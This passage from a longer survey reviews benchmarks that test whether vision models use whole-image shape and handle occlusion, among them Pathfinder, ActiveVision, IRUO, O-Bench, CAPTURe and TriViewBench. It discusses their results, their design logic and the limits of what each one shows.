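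*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a better measure. Each test item is a pair of images that arrange the same pieces differently to depict objects from two different categories. A model scores only if it recognises both. A model that averages evidence over separate pieces cannot distinguish the two images, so it gives them the same answer and gets at least one wrong. The study also tested a BagNet with patches large enough to span the seams between the pieces. It stayed at chance, so the seams did not reveal the answer.

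The best of the 86 models in that study were transformers trained on captions or without labels, including DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. When masks stopped distant patches from exchanging information, the high scorers lost the ability the study tested. The earlier finding that networks rely only on texture does not hold for this class of model.

### Shape on its own

A designer can also remove texture altogether. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the broadest test of this kind in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures became plain black silhouettes, while others showed a texture such as fur without any outline, or filled the frame with rows of small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall shape. Südostschweiz's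 *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that no network reproduced the human pattern across all the versions, and that the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only cue.

Matching people on every kind of altered picture is a very demanding criterion, so it isn't surprising that no network met it. The silhouette result is simpler and matters more. In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) reports the research team's view that the gap is structural and that more data or larger models won't close it. This claim is harder to accept, because an earlier experiment on outlines found that scale did help.

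*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks named objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. The images showed only disconnected fragments of each object's outline, at many levels of fragmentation. People stayed accurate even when the outline was badly broken up, but most networks did little better than chance. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that the exceptions were models trained on around five billion images, which began to approach human accuracy.

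The disagreement is partly about which networks people mean. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues only that feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, will stay biased towards texture until their architecture changes. Large transformers could overcome this bias without refuting that claim. Doshi (2025) is closer to a counterexample. Feed-forward convolutional networks trained on ordinary object recognition could not join aligned edge fragments into a contour, but they learned to after further training on that task. So the architecture permits at least this part of shape perception, but training on object photographs was not enough to teach it.

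### Two dots and a dashed curve

A model may still be able to identify an object in a silhouette or fragmented image from one distinctive corner of its outline. A stricter design ensures that no single patch carries any information about the answer. The standard example is Pathfinder, which Drew Linsley and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each image shows two white dots and several dashed curves on a black background, and the model has to determine whether the dots lie at the ends of the same curve.

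A designer can build such a task in four steps:

1. Draw two long dashed curves in random positions.
2. Put one dot at the end of a curve. Put the other dot at the far end of the same curve in half of the images, and at an end of the other curve in the rest.
3. Add shorter dashed curves as distractors, drawn in the same way for both answers.
4. Check that "yes" and "no" images match in everything that a model could measure locally, such as the number of dashes and how the ends of the curves look.

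Now suppose that the two long curves run side by side from left to right, one above the other. One dot sits at the left end of the upper or lower curve, the other at the right end of the upper or lower curve. The answer is "yes" if both are on the upper curve or both on the lower. A BagNet whose patches are too small to contain both dots gives the image a score of the form

S = f(left dot) + g(right dot) + c,

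where c comes from all the patches without a dot and is the same in all four images. For the model to be right every time, S must be positive for the two "yes" images and negative for the two "no" images:

f(upper) + g(upper) + c > 0 and f(lower) + g(lower) + c > 0,

f(upper) + g(lower) + c < 0 and f(lower) + g(upper) + c < 0.

The first two add up to a positive total and the last two to a negative one, but both totals contain the same terms, so no choice of f, g and c can work. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used a similar argument in *Perceptrons* (1969) to prove that a machine which adds up evidence from small regions can't tell whether a figure is connected. More data or better patch features would help a BagNet on ImageNet, but not here.

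Ten layers of 3×3 filters that don't shrink the image have a receptive field 21 pixels wide, so if the dots are 100 pixels apart, no unit receives input from both. This argument doesn't cover networks with larger receptive fields, for which the length of the curve and the distractors determine the difficulty. Real networks shrink the image between layers, which quickly widens the receptive field but blurs the image. If the image had only one curve, a blurred view would be enough, because a smear of ink from dot to dot would mean "yes". Distractors that pass within a few pixels of the curve merge with it in the blur, so the model has to keep fine detail and cover a long distance at once.

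A longer curve also gives any procedure that follows it dash by dash more chances to make an error. If the procedure picks the correct next dash 95% of the time, it stays on the curve for six dashes about 74% of the time and for 14 dashes about 49% of the time. People seem to follow curves in a similar way. Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues found in 1986 that people take longer to say whether two points lie on the same curve when the points are farther apart along it.

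Linsley and colleagues used curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. As the curves got longer, ordinary feed-forward networks needed many layers and parameters to stay accurate, and shallower ones failed. Their own network had a single layer of units with horizontal connections. Neighbouring units exchanged signals over several rounds, so activity could spread along a curve. This network matched or beat every feed-forward network they tried, including some with orders of magnitude more parameters.

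### Overlapping letters and same-different tasks

A model can solve Pathfinder with one rule, that each dash continues smoothly from the last. In 2020, Junkyung Kim and colleagues published a companion task, cluttered ABC (cABC), to test models when this rule isn't enough. Two letters overlap, distorted differently in every image, and the model has to say whether two dots are on the same letter. The lines cross and turn sharply, so knowing what an "R" looks like helps more than following the stroke.

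Kim and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of connections on Pathfinder and cABC. Networks with only feed-forward connections learned less well as either task became harder. Horizontal connections rescued learning on Pathfinder, while top-down connections helped on cABC. Top-down connections carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones, so a rough guess about the letter can guide the finer analysis. Since each task needed a different remedy, the failures have different causes, and a single score for "using the whole image" would hide that difference.

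In same-different tasks, the difficulty is in comparing rather than tracing. The image shows two unfamiliar shapes, and the model must judge whether they are identical. The algebra for the parallel curves also applies here, with "upper" and "lower" replaced by "shape A" and "shape B", because neither shape alone gives any information about the answer. In 2018 Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found that convolutional networks learned to judge shapes' relative positions fairly easily but struggled to judge whether they matched, and struggled more as the images became more varied. A network that received the two shapes separately did much better, which suggests that the difficulty was in keeping two objects apart while comparing them.

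Later work weakened the claim that feed-forward networks can't judge whether shapes are the same. Christina Funke and colleagues showed in 2021 that a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs reached high accuracy on the same family of problems. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers then found that such networks often failed when the shapes were drawn in a different style, so they had learned something narrower than a general rule for sameness. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of shape from transformers with the right pretraining, including CLIP. The shift from failure to success took about five years and came mostly from changes in training.

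### What solving Path-X showed

In 2020 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google included Pathfinder in the Long Range Arena, a set of tests for models that process long sequences. The models read the image's pixels one at a time, row by row, like words in a text. The ordinary version had 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 steps. The long version, Path-X, had 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384 steps, so vertically adjacent pixels were 128 steps apart. None of the models they tested did better than chance (50%) on Path-X.

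Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré solved it in 2021 with a model called S4, which keeps a running summary of its input and updates it at each step in a way designed to preserve information from far back. S4 scored 88%, and a later version scored 96%. For a while, this looked like proof that transformers lacked something S4 had. In 2023, Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta tested that idea by training ordinary transformers to fill in gaps in the test's own data before training them on the task. These transformers matched S4 on the Long Range Arena.

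A transformer connects every position to every other, so its design never prevented it from relating the two dots. But a model that can use the whole image may still not learn to if its only training signal is a yes-or-no label for each image. The result also doesn't show how well any of these models sees, because each was trained on a very large number of labelled examples of exactly this kind of picture. None would be expected to trace a rope in a photograph of a beach. A person can do Pathfinder after one sentence of instruction, and because chatbots also take instructions, designers can now test whether models can do the same.

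### ActiveVision

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark designed to make models use the whole image. It has 85 items, five images for each of 17 tasks, and the models get no training on them. Pathfinder is designed to prevent answers from a single patch, while ActiveVision is designed to prevent answers from a single description, since a chatbot could look once, put the image into words and reason from the words. The benchmark therefore places objects at arbitrary positions, uses new shapes in every image and draws paths as random smooth curves. Such images are hard to put into words. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise relations, far more than a caption can hold.

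A program first draws each puzzle, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws it as a realistic photograph without changing the counts or connections. Tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. The model sees only the photograph, and its answer has to match exactly. The 17 tasks fall into three families:

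| Family | What it demands | Example | GPT-5.5, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed scanning | Find and count everything of one kind | Count the closed loops in a tangle | 3 of 25 |
| Sequential traversal | Follow a connected structure in order | List the labelled points along a curve | 1 of 25 |
| Visual attribute transfer | Compare fine detail in distant regions | Count the copies of a template shape | 5 of 35 |

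OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best of the six models, with 10.6% overall, and it scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. With 85 items, a score of 10.6% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance. The human score is also evidence that the images are accurate, since people could not have matched the program's answers so often if GPT-image-2 had regularly lost a loop or added a stone.

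When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the images, it got 2 of 85 right, so a model can gain almost nothing from guessing likely numbers. With the images, GPT-5.5 also got 2 of 85 right at its lowest reasoning setting. The maximum setting cost nearly 100 times as much and added seven correct answers.

The errors differ between the task families. On counting tasks, every model undercounted, and missed a larger share when there was more to count. On three of the tracing tasks, the models went wrong in the first step or two, and no path was entirely correct across 18 test runs. On two of the comparison tasks, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences and rarely reported one that wasn't there. A model would make these errors if it answered "same" whenever it could not tell.

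Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models lack active observation, the ability to go back to the image as they reason. The results also fit a simpler explanation. Current models convert an image into a fixed string of numbers once, before they start to reason. If that step loses the fine detail at a rope crossing, the model can't recover it by going back to the numbers. The early failures on tracing would look the same in both cases.

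Access to tools matters here because a model that can run code can crop, enlarge and measure the original file. Of the three such agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, the one based on Fable 5 scored 50.6%, the one based on GPT-5.5 37.6%, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents gained most on comparison tasks, where code can cut out a template and measure it. On tracing, the Fable 5 agent solved 10 of 25 items and the GPT-5.5 agent solved 1, and none of the three agents solved any tangle of loops.

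One agent's failure to count the enclosed areas in a network of strands shows where code helps and where it falls short. In a connected network with V junctions and E strands that meet only at junctions, the number of enclosed areas is E − V + 1, so the task can be solved by adding up local evidence, although it seems to require a view of the whole image. The agent had the right formula, but its code misread the image because of the cracks between cobblestones. It found 56 of the 68 junctions and 67 of the 77 strands, so the agent answered 12 when the correct answer was 10. Looking at its own annotated picture would have revealed the missing strands. But more looking doesn't guarantee a better result. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question.

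### Is the gap general?

ActiveVision gives the most extreme figures among recent comparisons with people. In October 2026, Scale AI reported a wide gap between models and people on the visual test Humanity's Sixth Sense. In the same month, a model matched human performance on Andon Labs' Blueprint-Bench 2.

| Test | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision, looking only | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| ActiveVision, with code | 50.6% | 96.1% |
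| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 0.586 | 0.586 |

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws the floor plan. The score runs from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. Half of it comes from the Jaccard similarity of the connections between rooms,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A is the set of connections in the agent's plan and B the set in the real apartment. If an apartment has five connections and the agent draws four, of which three are right, J is 3/6, or 0.5. No single photograph shows the layout, so the task does require the agent to combine evidence from many places.

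Part of the contrast between the two tests comes from the models' ages. Gemini 4 Carbon, which tied with people on floor plans, is newer than any model in the ActiveVision study. Andon Labs also tested all six ActiveVision models on the floor plans, and the best two, GPT-5.5 (0.362) and Fable 5 (0.386), scored roughly two thirds of the human figure. On ActiveVision, the same two reached 11% and 4% of the human score without tools, and 39% and 53% with tools, which the floor-plan agents also have. Claude Opus 4.8, the third model that Zhang and colleagues tested with tools, reached about a quarter of the human score on both benchmarks. So a good part of the difference between the benchmarks disappears when the same models work under similar conditions. The scales are not equivalent, though, because Blueprint-Bench 2 gives credit for a partly correct plan and ActiveVision gives none for a count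 that is off by one.

The rest may come from how much a model can infer without looking closely. Apartments resemble one another, with bathrooms off hallways and kitchens next to living rooms, and the agents keep a notepad between apartments. Andon Labs report that the best models use it to collect knowledge about typical layouts. A random tangle of rope has no typical layout to learn. Assembly instructions fall somewhere between. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models look for mistakes in a photograph of assembled IKEA furniture. The best result rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026. The task resembles ActiveVision's comparisons, on which GPT-5.5 missed nearly everything, so newer models have probably improved at comparing details as well. They may also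 find a backwards shelf easier to spot than a slightly altered blob, because they know how shelves are normally fitted.

The tie on floor plans is less firm than it looks. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the two scores of 0.586 come from different sets of apartments. The scoring also accepts a mirror image of the right plan, so an agent can confuse left and right throughout an apartment without losing points. And people scored far below 1 on floor plans, whereas they were nearly perfect on ActiveVision. A model that matches people on a task they find hard may still be unable to follow a rope from one end to the other.

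## What does occlusion test beyond missing pixels?

A model following a rope through a tangle has to use the whole image, but all the evidence it needs is there. Occlusion removes some of the evidence, and how much that matters depends on the question. A sofa that hides half a dog makes it only a little harder to tell that there is a dog, but much harder to tell whether the dog is sitting or standing.

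### Recognition, completion and inference

Occlusion benchmarks measure three abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Recognition means naming an object from its visible part, so a model can recognize a heavily occluded object without representing that the object continues behind whatever is in front of it. For example, a classifier that identifies dogs by their fur needs only a visible patch of fur.

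Amodal completion means inferring the hidden part of an object from its visible part and the surroundings, for example working out where the dog's hind legs are and where its body ends. Psychologists call it "amodal" because people perceive the hidden part as present without seeing any colour or brightness there. The ability appears early in life. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke repeatedly showed four-month-old babies a rod that slid back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends in view. Then they removed the block and showed either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two short rods. Babies tend to look longer at things new to them, so they had probably seen the two ends as one rod.

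Occlusion can also test inference about objects with no visible part. If a sofa stands in front of a row of evenly spaced chairs, a person can use the spacing of the visible chairs to work out how many are hidden.

A high score for an object's whole outline doesn't show that a program completed the hidden part. Programs that complete objects usually draw the full outline, and researchers often score it by its Jaccard similarity to the true outline, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sofa hides 20% of a dog and a program outlines exactly the visible 80%. The program has completed nothing, but J = 0.8, which looks like a good score. To test completion, the designer has to score the hidden part separately or ask a question that can be answered only by inferring the hidden part.

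### The extra time that people need

People take longer to recognise an object from fragments than to recognise it whole. In 2018 Hanlin Tang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles through a few small windows that revealed less than 15% of the object. The volunteers still named the category far more often than chance. They did much worse when visual noise replaced the picture within a fraction of a second. The same noise impaired recognition of whole objects less. Psychologists use this kind of noise, called a mask, to interrupt processing that continues after the first wave of signals has passed through the visual system.

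In the team's recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, activity that distinguished between objects arrived later when the object was only partly visible, and the delay tended to be longer where the mask impaired recognition more. Feed-forward networks such as AlexNet did badly on these pictures. Adding recurrent connections near the top of a network, so that its units could update one another over several steps, recovered much of the lost accuracy. The network stored its response to each whole object as a stable state, and its response to a fragment moved step by step towards one of these states.

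The viewing time a benchmark designer chooses therefore affects what a human score measures. For occluded objects, a single masked glance, as in the texture–shape experiment, would cut off some of the processing the test is meant to measure.

### Real occluders, boxes and fences

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tests recognition with IRUO, a dataset of about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, such as parrots, tigers and airplanes. The images are cropped from videos in which things pass in front of one another, and the object in each is fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. The researchers trained the models only on images of fully visible objects. Twenty volunteers also classified 200 images each, and the researchers dropped the two who did consistently worse than others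 on the same images.

| Accuracy on the images that people also saw | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet, built to handle occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Although Swin is a feed-forward network, it stayed within three points of people. This doesn't contradict the 2018 experiments, because they hid more than 85% of each object, while IRUO's hardest level starts at 50%. The comparison may also make the models look a little better than they are, because Kassaw and colleagues filtered out small and blurry images until the best models scored about 90% with nothing hidden. The models that did best on whole objects mostly did best on occluded ones too, so none seems to have a specific advantage with occlusion.

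The researchers also artificially covered parts of the images that had nothing hidden. These are the results on the full test set, with more than half of the object hidden. DeiT is another vision transformer, and ResNeXt-50 is a CNN.

| What hides the object | Swin | DeiT | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 86.2% | 81.1% |
| Black box | 78.5% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| White box | 72.2% | 72.8% | 54.7% |
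| Box of random noise | 77.1% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| Pasted object | 69.8% | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Box with zebra stripes | 76.2% | 35.9% | 26.7% |
| Real occluder | 59.4% | 57.4% | 49.6% |

Changing the occluding box from black to white lowered Swin's accuracy by six points. Zebra stripes halved DeiT's accuracy but hardly affected Swin's. Zebra is one of IRUO's 23 categories, so the striped box hides evidence for the right answer and may also add evidence for a wrong one. Any occluder with its own edges and colours can distract a model in this way, including the geometric shapes that cover the photographs in one of LAION-C's distortions.

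Seeing an occluder can help people recognise what it covers. In a 1981 demonstration, Albert Bregman cut irregular pieces out of several letter Bs. The remaining fragments look meaningless on a plain page, but most people see the Bs at once when a dark blot of ink fills the gaps. The blot shows which edges belong to the letters and which are only where the blot covers them. An occluder the same colour as the background hides just as much of the letters without providing that information.

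Apart from zebra stripes, real occluders were the hardest for all three models, but the real and artificial images aren't matched. The artificial ones start from crops of unobstructed objects, while the real ones come from crowded scenes where, for example, one cat may sit in front of another. These scenes probably account for some of Swin's 19-point gap between black boxes and real occluders. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models. But their statistical test shows only that the rankings under different occluders agree more than random rankings would, which is easy to achieve when some models are much better than others. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT ranked fourth of 14 models under real occluders and eighth under zebra stripes, while the much older VGG-16 rose from thirteenth to seventh.

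The arrangement of the hidden pixels matters too. Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with solid grey boxes or with grey lines and grids, like a fence. When boxes hid 70% to 90% of an object, Swin nearly matched people. When lines or grids hid the same share, it fell about nine points further behind them. Dots of four pixels or smaller also hurt Swin more, relative to people, than dots of eight pixels or larger. Swin first cuts the image into patches four pixels wide, so a fine mesh can put some occluder into every patch, while a large occluder covers whole patches and leaves others clean. The human figures for these two experiments come from only five volunteers each, with 50 images per person.

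### Completing the hidden part

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built O-Bench to test how well vision-language models mentally complete partly hidden objects. They chose photographs in which the target object was fully visible, had an image generator make a plausible second object, and pasted it in front. The rest of the photograph stayed the same, and they knew exactly what the new object hid. The benchmark has 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 22 models tested.

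| Question | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| What follows from the complete object? (for example, a truck's number of tyres) | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

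Most models tended to say that occluded objects were unoccluded, and when they misjudged how much was hidden, they usually guessed too low. A model that mistook the visible part for the whole object would make both errors. On questions about the complete object's appearance, average accuracy fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when 40% or more was. When Liu and colleagues let three models reason at length before answering, each model's overall score rose by about five points.

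*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) has two tasks that look similar but test different things. In one, the model sees a street scene with half or 80% of it covered by squares and must choose which of four complete pictures it came from. The wrong pictures have much the same content, slightly out of alignment.

| | 50% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
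| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 57.1% | 37.0% |
| People | 96.1% | 98.0% |

The task doesn't seem to require people to fill in the scene, since they did no worse when more of it was hidden. The uncovered squares match only one of the four pictures, so careful comparison is enough. The models' low scores therefore reflect their ability to compare fine detail more than their ability to complete a scene. Consistent with this, GPT-5's average on this group of tasks rose by 11 points when the images went from 512 to 2,048 pixels wide.

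In the other task, the model sees a photograph with a small tile cut out and must choose which of four similar tiles from the same photograph fills the hole. It has nothing to match directly, so it must continue the edges and textures around the hole. People scored 94.1%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored 23.7% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 100,000 examples of each task, and its accuracy on this task rose from 24.3% to 42.8%.

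### The answerability rule

A question about an occluded scene is fair only if the visible part determines the answer. If two plausible scenes would produce the same image, the right answer must be the same for both. Suppose a box covers part of a random pile of coins. The designer can count the coins under it, but the visible coins are consistent with ten hidden coins or none, so even perfect vision could not determine the right number.

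O-Bench relies on ordinary regularities, such as trucks having the same number of tyres on both sides. People chose the right description 91.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the visible part is usually enough to determine the answer. A designer can ensure this more strictly by using a regular pattern or showing the same scene from a second position.

### Counting behind a box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count objects arranged in a regular pattern, such as a grid, circle or triangle, when a black box covers some of them. The model has to give the total, including the hidden objects. The prompt tells it to assume that the pattern continues behind the box, because a grid could have a gap there. The benchmark has 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings. The photographs contain 61 objects on average, 14 of them hidden, and the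 drawings contain 5 to 15 dots or squares. Every image also exists without the box, so the benchmark can measure how the box affects counting.

They score the answers with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE:

sMAPE = 100 × (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|),

where yᵢ is the true number for image i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer and n is the number of images. Zero is perfect, and an answer without a number counts as 100%. In one photograph with 20 bread rolls, GPT-4o answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11.1%. An answer of 24 would have cost 4/44, or 9.1%, so the formula punishes undercounting slightly more than overcounting.

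On 100 of the covered photographs, three students who were new to the task had an average error of 3.79%, compared with 14.09% for GPT-4o. When the true count is 100, the students' error is equivalent to answering about 93, and GPT-4o's to answering about 75. On 100 drawings, the students' error was 0.92% and GPT-4o's was 8.40%.

The paired images show how much of this has to do with the box:

| Error (lower is better) | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, box |
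|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34% | 14.75% | 5.90% | 9.71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96% | 29.33% | 6.63% | 11.74% |
| InternVL2 | 26.17% | 32.90% | 16.44% | 17.57% |
| Molmo | 25.90% | 32.49% | 8.40% | 17.73% |

On photographs, GPT-4o counted almost as badly without the box as with it. Most of its gap to people comes from counting visible objects, and the box adds only 1.4 points. The drawings test inference better because up to 15 clean dots are easier to count. Error there grew with the number of hidden objects and depended much less on the total number. Pothiraj and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the hidden part, not in the size of the pattern. GPT-4o was a partial exception because it favoured certain totals, such as 8, 9, 10 and 12, and did well when one of them was correct.

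A low error doesn't prove inference either. Pothiraj and colleagues also ran CountGD, a program trained only to count visible objects, on the 149 photographs that had not been in its training data. Its error rose from 3.15% without the box to 10.34% with it. That was still lower than the error of all four vision-language models, even though CountGD ignored everything behind the box. On the drawings, a perfect counter of visible objects would have an error of very roughly 16%, based on the average numbers of visible and hidden objects. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, but not InternVL2 or Molmo, had lower errors than that, so those two probably inferred some of the hidden dots.

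### Hints that separate counting from inference

To find out where the errors came from, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models extra help with the covered photographs. One version listed the coordinates of every visible object as text. Another listed the coordinates of all the objects, including the hidden ones, so the model only had to count the entries. In a third, an image generator replaced the box with a prediction of what was behind it.

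| Error on photographs | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, no hint | 14.75% | 32.90% | 29.33% |
| Box replaced by a generated guess | 15.89% | 31.12% | 22.64% |
| Box, coordinates of visible objects | 9.20% | 25.13% | 17.70% |
| Box, coordinates of all objects | 2.93% | 17.48% | 9.62% |

Given the coordinates of every object, GPT-4o had an error of 2.93%, so it can count when it doesn't have to locate the objects itself. Removing the hidden objects' coordinates raised its error by 6.3 points, which roughly measures the difficulty of inferring where those objects are. Removing the rest raised it by another 5.6 points, which roughly measures the difficulty of finding the visible objects in the photograph. These measures overlap because the visible objects' coordinates also help with inference, since a model can continue a series of evenly spaced numbers without any visual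 skill.

GPT-4o had a lower error on a covered photograph when given the coordinates of the visible objects (9.20%) than on the uncovered photograph without them (13.34%). For this model, seeing the visible objects was a bigger obstacle than working out the hidden ones. The generated guesses helped Qwen2-VL most and did not help GPT-4o, and they sometimes broke the pattern.

### A second view

*TriViewBench* (Chen and Guo, 2026) satisfies the answerability rule by showing each computer-generated scene of stacked objects from the front, the side and above. In scenes with heavy occlusion, at least one object is less than 30% visible from the front or the side but more than 60% visible from the other of those two views. In scenes with light occlusion, every object is more than 60% visible from both the front and the side. Three people answered 99.25% of a sample of 400 questions correctly, so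 the questions are answerable.

The designers vary occlusion and the number of objects separately. On counting questions, the results were:

| Counting accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 objects, light occlusion | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| 1–5 objects, heavy occlusion | 66.7% | 82.9% |
| 6–10 objects, light occlusion | 45.3% | 79.8% |
| 6–10 objects, heavy occlusion | 35.2% | 61.5% |

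Extra objects lowered GPT-4o's score more than extra occlusion did, the reverse of the pattern in CAPTURe's drawings. This is probably because a model can count dots in a grid as groups, row by row, but has to find objects in a random scene one by one. Gemini lost 8 points with heavy occlusion and 11 with more objects, but 29 with both.

Some questions are about hidden objects, such as how many objects are completely invisible from the front. The 18 models averaged 47% to 50% on these counts when there were few objects and about 28% when there were many. The second view also adds a difficulty, because the model has to recognise the same object in both pictures. When models counted the visible objects in a single front or side view, they mostly counted too few. When they had to combine all three views, 36.8% of their answers were too high and 18.2% too low, as would happen if they counted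 some objects once per view.

Real photographs make the rule harder to enforce. *SpatialMosaic* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains about a million test questions generated from 3D scans of rooms and streets. Each question comes with two to five photographs that overlap only a little. A program uses the scan to compute the share of each object's surface points hidden behind something else in each photograph, and keeps the object only if this share is below 90% in at least one. Human reviewers rejected 272 of 3,000 sampled questions because they were unclear, had wrong answers or could not be answered from the photographs.

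Volunteers averaged 46.9% on 300 questions from the hardest part of the benchmark, which include estimates of sizes and distances, so a model's low score on such questions doesn't show that it fails where people would succeed. Lee and colleagues did find that models' accuracy fell as occlusion increased, which is evidence that occlusion makes the questions harder for them. TriViewBench uses less realistic, computer-generated scenes, but people score near 100% on it, so a model's errors are easier to interpret.

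### Partly hidden objects in 2026

The models in CAPTURe date from 2024. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma, May 2026) tests six newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, on 3,034 items. An image generator produced the pictures, which mostly show cluttered indoor scenes such as kitchen counters and desks. Trained annotators wrote the correct answers and graded every response by hand.

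Three of the tasks are differently worded questions about occlusion. The model must identify which partly hidden objects would become fully visible if a given object were removed, the smallest set of objects to remove to make a given object fully visible, or what would be visible through a given object if it were transparent. In two planning tasks, which use only visible objects, the model must say which objects to swap to reach a given left-to-right order without collisions.

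| Correct answers | Remove one object | Smallest set to remove | Make it transparent | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 23% | 36% | 25% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 24% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15% | 9% | 6% | 68% | 53% |

Across all six models, accuracy was 6% to 45% on occlusion and 53% to 97% on planning. Judging by their planning scores, the models could interpret these generated pictures, match names to objects, and reply with a bare list of objects as the prompt required, so problems with these steps don't explain the lower occlusion scores. Awkward wording is also unlikely to be the cause, since three different wordings gave similar results.

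The contrast gives limited support to Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that the models know what a scene contains but not how it is laid out in depth, because the planning tasks are easier in other ways. Left-to-right order is visible in a flat picture. In the one-swap task, the prompt names four objects, which make six pairs, so a guess among them is right about one time in six. An occlusion answer is a list of unknown length and gets no credit unless it is complete. A model that judged each of three objects correctly 75% of the time would get the full list right 42% of the time, close to Gemini 3.1's score. Maheshwari and colleagues also report no human accuracy, and people might find the lists hard too, for example when a lamp covers a few pixels of a vase.

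The tasks are narrower than the phrase "hidden objects" suggests. The removal questions are about objects already partly in view, so they test whether a model can tell which object covers which, much like O-Bench's simplest questions. The model doesn't have to infer anything from a pattern or a second view.

### What the search for a cause can support

Maheshwari and colleagues examined the internal processing of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 163 occlusion questions that it got wrong. They first measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. Less than 5% of the attention to the image went to the region at the correct depth, where the answer lay. They compare this with a baseline of one third because they divided the image into three regions, but the regions differ in size. If the relevant region covers 4% of the image, evenly spread attention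 would give it 4%, so the result doesn't show by itself that the model neglected that region.

They then replaced parts of the image with noise and restored the model's original internal signals at one stage at a time to see where this brought back the original answer. Restoring them inside the image encoder or at the start of the language model worked almost completely. Restoring them at the merger, which sits between the two and combines each block of four neighbouring image patches into one, recovered only 15% to 30%. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that the model loses its information about depth there.

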